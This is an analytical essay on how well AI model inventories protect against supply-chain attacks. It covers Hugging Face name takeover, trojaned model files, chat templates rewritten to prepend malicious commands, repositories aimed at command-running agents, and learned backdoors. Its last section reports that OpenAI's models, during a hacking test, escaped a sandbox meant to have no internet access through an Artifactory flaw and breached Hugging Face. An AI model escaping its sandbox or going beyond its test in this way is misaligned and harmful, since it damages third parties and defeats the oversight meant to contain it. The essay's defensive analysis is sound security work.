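Models on Hugging Face have two-part names, with the author first and the model second. A program that requests "LarkfieldLab/Larkfield-7B" gets whatever is currently stored under that name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, showed that after an author deletes their account, anyone can register the author's name, recreate the full model name and supply a different model to every program that still requests the old one.

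Whether users get any warning depends on how the original author left. If Larkfield Lab deletes its account, downloads fail until the stranger registers the old name. But if another company buys the lab and takes over its models before the lab deletes the account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new owner, and downloads keep working. When a stranger registers the old name, the redirect stops and the same request returns the stranger's model. Users see no outage, so they have no reason to check their code.

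Saraf and Balassiano, who work for the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried this on two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. On Google's Vertex AI, they found several models still listed as verified whose authors had left Hugging Face. They registered one of those authors' names, uploaded a model containing code that gave them remote access, and got into the container that ran it. The same method gave them initial access to the customer's cloud environment on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They then removed the code from both models. They also found thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known, that request models under names anyone could claim.

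The researchers told Google about the problem in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment. When the research came out that September, anyone who fetched models by name alone was still at risk. The research describes demonstrations and doesn't report any criminal use of the method.

An inventory that identifies a model only by name won't reveal the swap, because the name stays the same. If the inventory also records a hash, anyone who compares it with the downloaded file's hash will discover the swap. Saraf and Balassiano recommend having the program request a specific commit, which is an exact version of the repository. The stranger's new repository wouldn't contain that commit, so the download should fail. An inventory is a sensible place to record the commit, but this protects the program only if the download command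 uses it.

A firm could also check that the author of each model on its list still exists. It would have to search its code too, because model names turn up in default settings and comments, where someone compiling an inventory could easily overlook them.

### Malware in model repositories

The evidence that attackers put malware on model hubs is much stronger. In 2024 the software company JFrog flagged about 100 models on Hugging Face that could run hidden code when loaded, according to Ferra.ru's *Hugging Face*. Most seemed to be harmless proofs of concept, but JFrog judged 10 to be malicious. Those 10 used pickle, a file format that can execute commands when a program opens the file. One opened a remote connection to the user's machine, though it did nothing further in JFrog's test environment.

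In May 2026 the AI security company HiddenLayer found a repository that impersonated OpenAI's Privacy Filter. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attackers copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and added instructions to run a file that installed password-stealing malware on Windows. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, so the download count is a poor guide to the number of victims. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated.

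A tool that builds an AIBOM from a model's public page would have copied OpenAI's description of the real model into the record for the malware. That record could have been about as complete as one for the real model. It would have listed the author as "Open-OSS", which is easy to mistake for "OpenAI" in a long list.

The inventory becomes more useful once somebody has exposed the fake. HiddenLayer published the names of the repositories and the hashes of the malicious files, so a firm that had recorded a hash for every file could search for them. Searching for one hash wouldn't have been enough, because another account had uploaded six repositories in April with a script that did nearly the same thing but had a different hash. HiddenLayer noticed the connection because some of the suspicious accounts that liked the fake also followed the other account.

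A larger search followed in November. A security researcher called Düzgün examined 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, according to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT. That is about one in 650,000. The Hong Kong news site HK01 reported that people had downloaded the five 2,428 times by 27 November and 2,807 times by the 29th, by which time Hugging Face had removed them all.

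In two of the five repositories, the attackers had attached a Windows trojan to the end of the model file, which the programs that run models don't read. The model still worked normally. The attackers also changed its chat template so that every answer began with a command, which would start the trojan only if the user ran it. The trojan could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam. The other three repositories were designed to get AI agents that can run commands themselves to fetch a script. Düzgün couldn't establish what the script did.

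The two models with the trojan were also altered after release. The attackers published them on 14 and 16 November and changed the template on the 26th. This file format stores the template in the same file as the weights, so the change gave the file a new hash even if every weight stayed the same. A firm that had recorded the hash on 20 November could have noticed the difference when it downloaded the model again, but it might not have been alarmed, since honest publishers update their files too. A signature wouldn't have helped, because the attackers could have signed both versions with their own account.

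Staying on the earlier version would have kept out the harmful template, but perhaps not the trojan. HK01 writes that the early files were clean, but HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a summary of a Japanese report, says that both files contained the trojan from the start and lacked only a way to launch it. If so, a firm could have had a dormant trojan on its disk even though the file's hash matched.

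Scanning a model file helps more against these attacks than any inventory entry. Düzgün released a free tool, GGUF Radar, that looks for hidden programs and suspicious template instructions without running the model. It can also write a cleaned copy that keeps the original weights. Switching to a safer file format solves only part of the problem. According to Spectrum Security analysts cited by HK01, Safetensors doesn't allow extra data at the end of a file, but models in that format still depend on a separate template that an attacker can alter.

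### When every entry is correct

In the remaining five attacks, the inventory can be accurate and the buyer still has no warning.

If a base model is compromised, the lineage entry lets an insurer find 30 affected systems among 400. How much this helps depends on the kind of compromise. Malware attached to a file normally doesn't carry over when someone fine-tunes the model and saves new weights, although a harmful chat template may. A learned backdoor can survive in the weights. The lineage entry is therefore most useful against learned backdoors, the threat with the least evidence from real attacks.

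*Poisoned training data* is harder to trace. A few hundred documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor, and the provenance entry is unlikely to mention them. Once someone identifies the poisoned documents, a detailed entry can show which models might have learned from them, but many publishers don't supply one. Erfan and colleagues cite earlier research that found publishers on Hugging Face disclose little about their training datasets.

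A *developer who plants a backdoor* won't mention it in the record, but the producer entry helps a buyer find the developer's other products after someone exposes the backdoor. Limits on what the model can do are more useful because they work even if nobody knows the backdoor exists. For example, if a person at the shop had to approve every refund above a small amount, a thief would gain much less from the autumn-leaflet phrase.

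The renter of a hosted model can't check its hash, and a provider that changes the model without notice may well leave the version number unchanged. The renter would do better to send the same prompts every week and compare the answers, using enough prompts to distinguish a model change from the normal variation in answers. If the model does seem to have changed, the inventory shows which of the renter's systems use that provider.

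*Theft of the weights* is mostly a problem for the developer. A hash can identify an exact copy, but a thief can defeat this by changing one weight. The statistical tests that compare two models' weights would be more useful for identifying an altered copy. A private list of where each copy of the weights is stored would help the developer work out what an intruder could have taken. It would also help an intruder, so the developer shouldn't include it in the inventory it gives to customers.

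### What a lack of reported backdoors is worth

The evidence for these attacks is uneven. Outsiders have repeatedly found malicious files and impostor repositories uploaded by strangers to a public hub. Name takeovers have been demonstrated on two commercial services. The evidence for learned backdoors in language models comes mostly from laboratory studies in which researchers planted the backdoors themselves.

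One explanation is that attackers rarely bother with learned backdoors. They can attach the same trojan to any popular model without training anything, and it starts stealing passwords as soon as a victim runs the model. To profit from a backdoor in the weights, an attacker usually has to know what the model will be used for, plant suitable behaviour, and wait for somebody to deploy it, so an ordinary criminal would probably choose the trojan.

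The other explanation is that people are bad at finding backdoors. A hidden Windows program is easier to find because it is a recognisable object in a place where it doesn't belong, and its victims may notice missing money. A backdoor in a model's weights has no separate file, and its trigger may come up only when the attacker uses it. The result can also look like an ordinary mistake, such as one undeserved refund, which wouldn't usually lead a shop to suspect the weights.

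An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a hub contains five malicious files, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being discovered and reported within a year. The chance that nobody reports any of them is about 1 in 3,000, so a year without reports would be strong evidence that there were fewer than five. Now suppose that the hub contains learned backdoors and each has a 1 per cent chance of discovery. With five backdoors, the chance of a year without reports is 95 per cent. With fifty, it is still 61 per cent. Hearing nothing would barely help anyone decide between five and fifty. (This assumes that each discovery is independent of the others.)

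Düzgün's search covered 3.27 million repositories, but it looked for hidden programs and suspicious instructions, so it would have missed a model with ordinary files and a backdoor in its weights. Backdoor scanners exist, but the published results cover a narrow range of backdoors and a few dozen models.

Both explanations are probably partly right. A small firm that downloads public models should deal with malicious files and impersonation first, because those attacks are known to happen and the checks take little effort. This reasoning is less reassuring for an organisation that a well-funded attacker might single out, because such an attacker can wait and has the most reason to pick a method that nobody is likely to detect.

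### The July 2026 incident

Proponents of inventories have claimed the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face as support for their case. AI agents broke into part of the company's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models had carried it out, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities, and the models searched for the answers to the test.

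Simberkoff argued in SC Media that the incident showed a need for AI inventories to speed up responses. She wrote that when an AI system behaves unexpectedly, teams need to trace the models, tools, permissions, data sources and services involved. That is true, but Hugging Face and OpenAI had to answer different questions.

Hugging Face had to find out who was inside its systems, what they had reached, and whether they had changed anything the public downloads. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how responders used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which let them reconstruct the timeline and identify the stolen credentials. An inventory of Hugging Face's own components couldn't have replaced that log.

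An inventory couldn't have identified the intruder either. On 16 July Hugging Face still didn't know which model was behind the attack, and an attack doesn't normally reveal the hash of the model that carried it out. A library of supplier inventories wouldn't have helped, because the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype. OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release that model, so no customer would have had a record of it.

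A component list wouldn't have given much warning either. The intruders got in with a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's processing software run their code. A software inventory could have listed that software, but the attack relied partly on flaws that nobody had reported, so a search for known flaws wouldn't have found them.

Inventories are more useful for answering the last question, whether anything had changed. Hugging Face reported that its container images and published packages were clean, and that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. A customer with hashes recorded before 11 July could have checked its own models instead of relying on that statement. The insurer could have listed every system that used a model from Hugging Face and compared the files' hashes with the recorded ones. As far as anyone knows, the comparison would have found nothing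 wrong, but ruling out altered files quickly is valuable during an incident.

A register of test runs, listing the models, tools, credentials and owner of each, could have helped OpenAI identify which of its own systems was causing trouble, but its technical report on the incident suggests that identification wasn't the main problem. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. They knew which evaluation was responsible but underestimated what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

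The dates after the breach support the same conclusion. The intrusion ended on 13 July, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, and it connected that activity to Hugging Face on 20 July. A good register might have saved part of the day between detecting the activity and making the connection. It wouldn't have shortened the six days before anyone at OpenAI noticed, because that required better monitoring.

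A permissions entry could even have misled the responders. OpenAI had designed the test environment without direct internet access, and an inventory would presumably have recorded that. The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the software that supplied them with code packages. An inventory of a system's intended connections cannot include those that an attacker has yet to create.

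Once someone finds such a flaw, other users of the software need to know whether they are affected. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory and had flagged the malicious models in 2024. Any firm with a decent register of its software could then check whether it ran Artifactory. An inventory is useful for this, but an ordinary software list is enough.

Part of the incident does support Simberkoff's broader kind of inventory, which would also cover permissions. Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution, and a firm could do that faster if it had a list of the systems that held them. The firm would have to keep that list itself, because a model's supplier doesn't know which tokens its customers use. Many firms would first have to find out what their employees are building. SC Media quotes a 2026 industry report in which 21.1 per cent of organisations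 didn't know whether their employees were building AI agents with unapproved tools.
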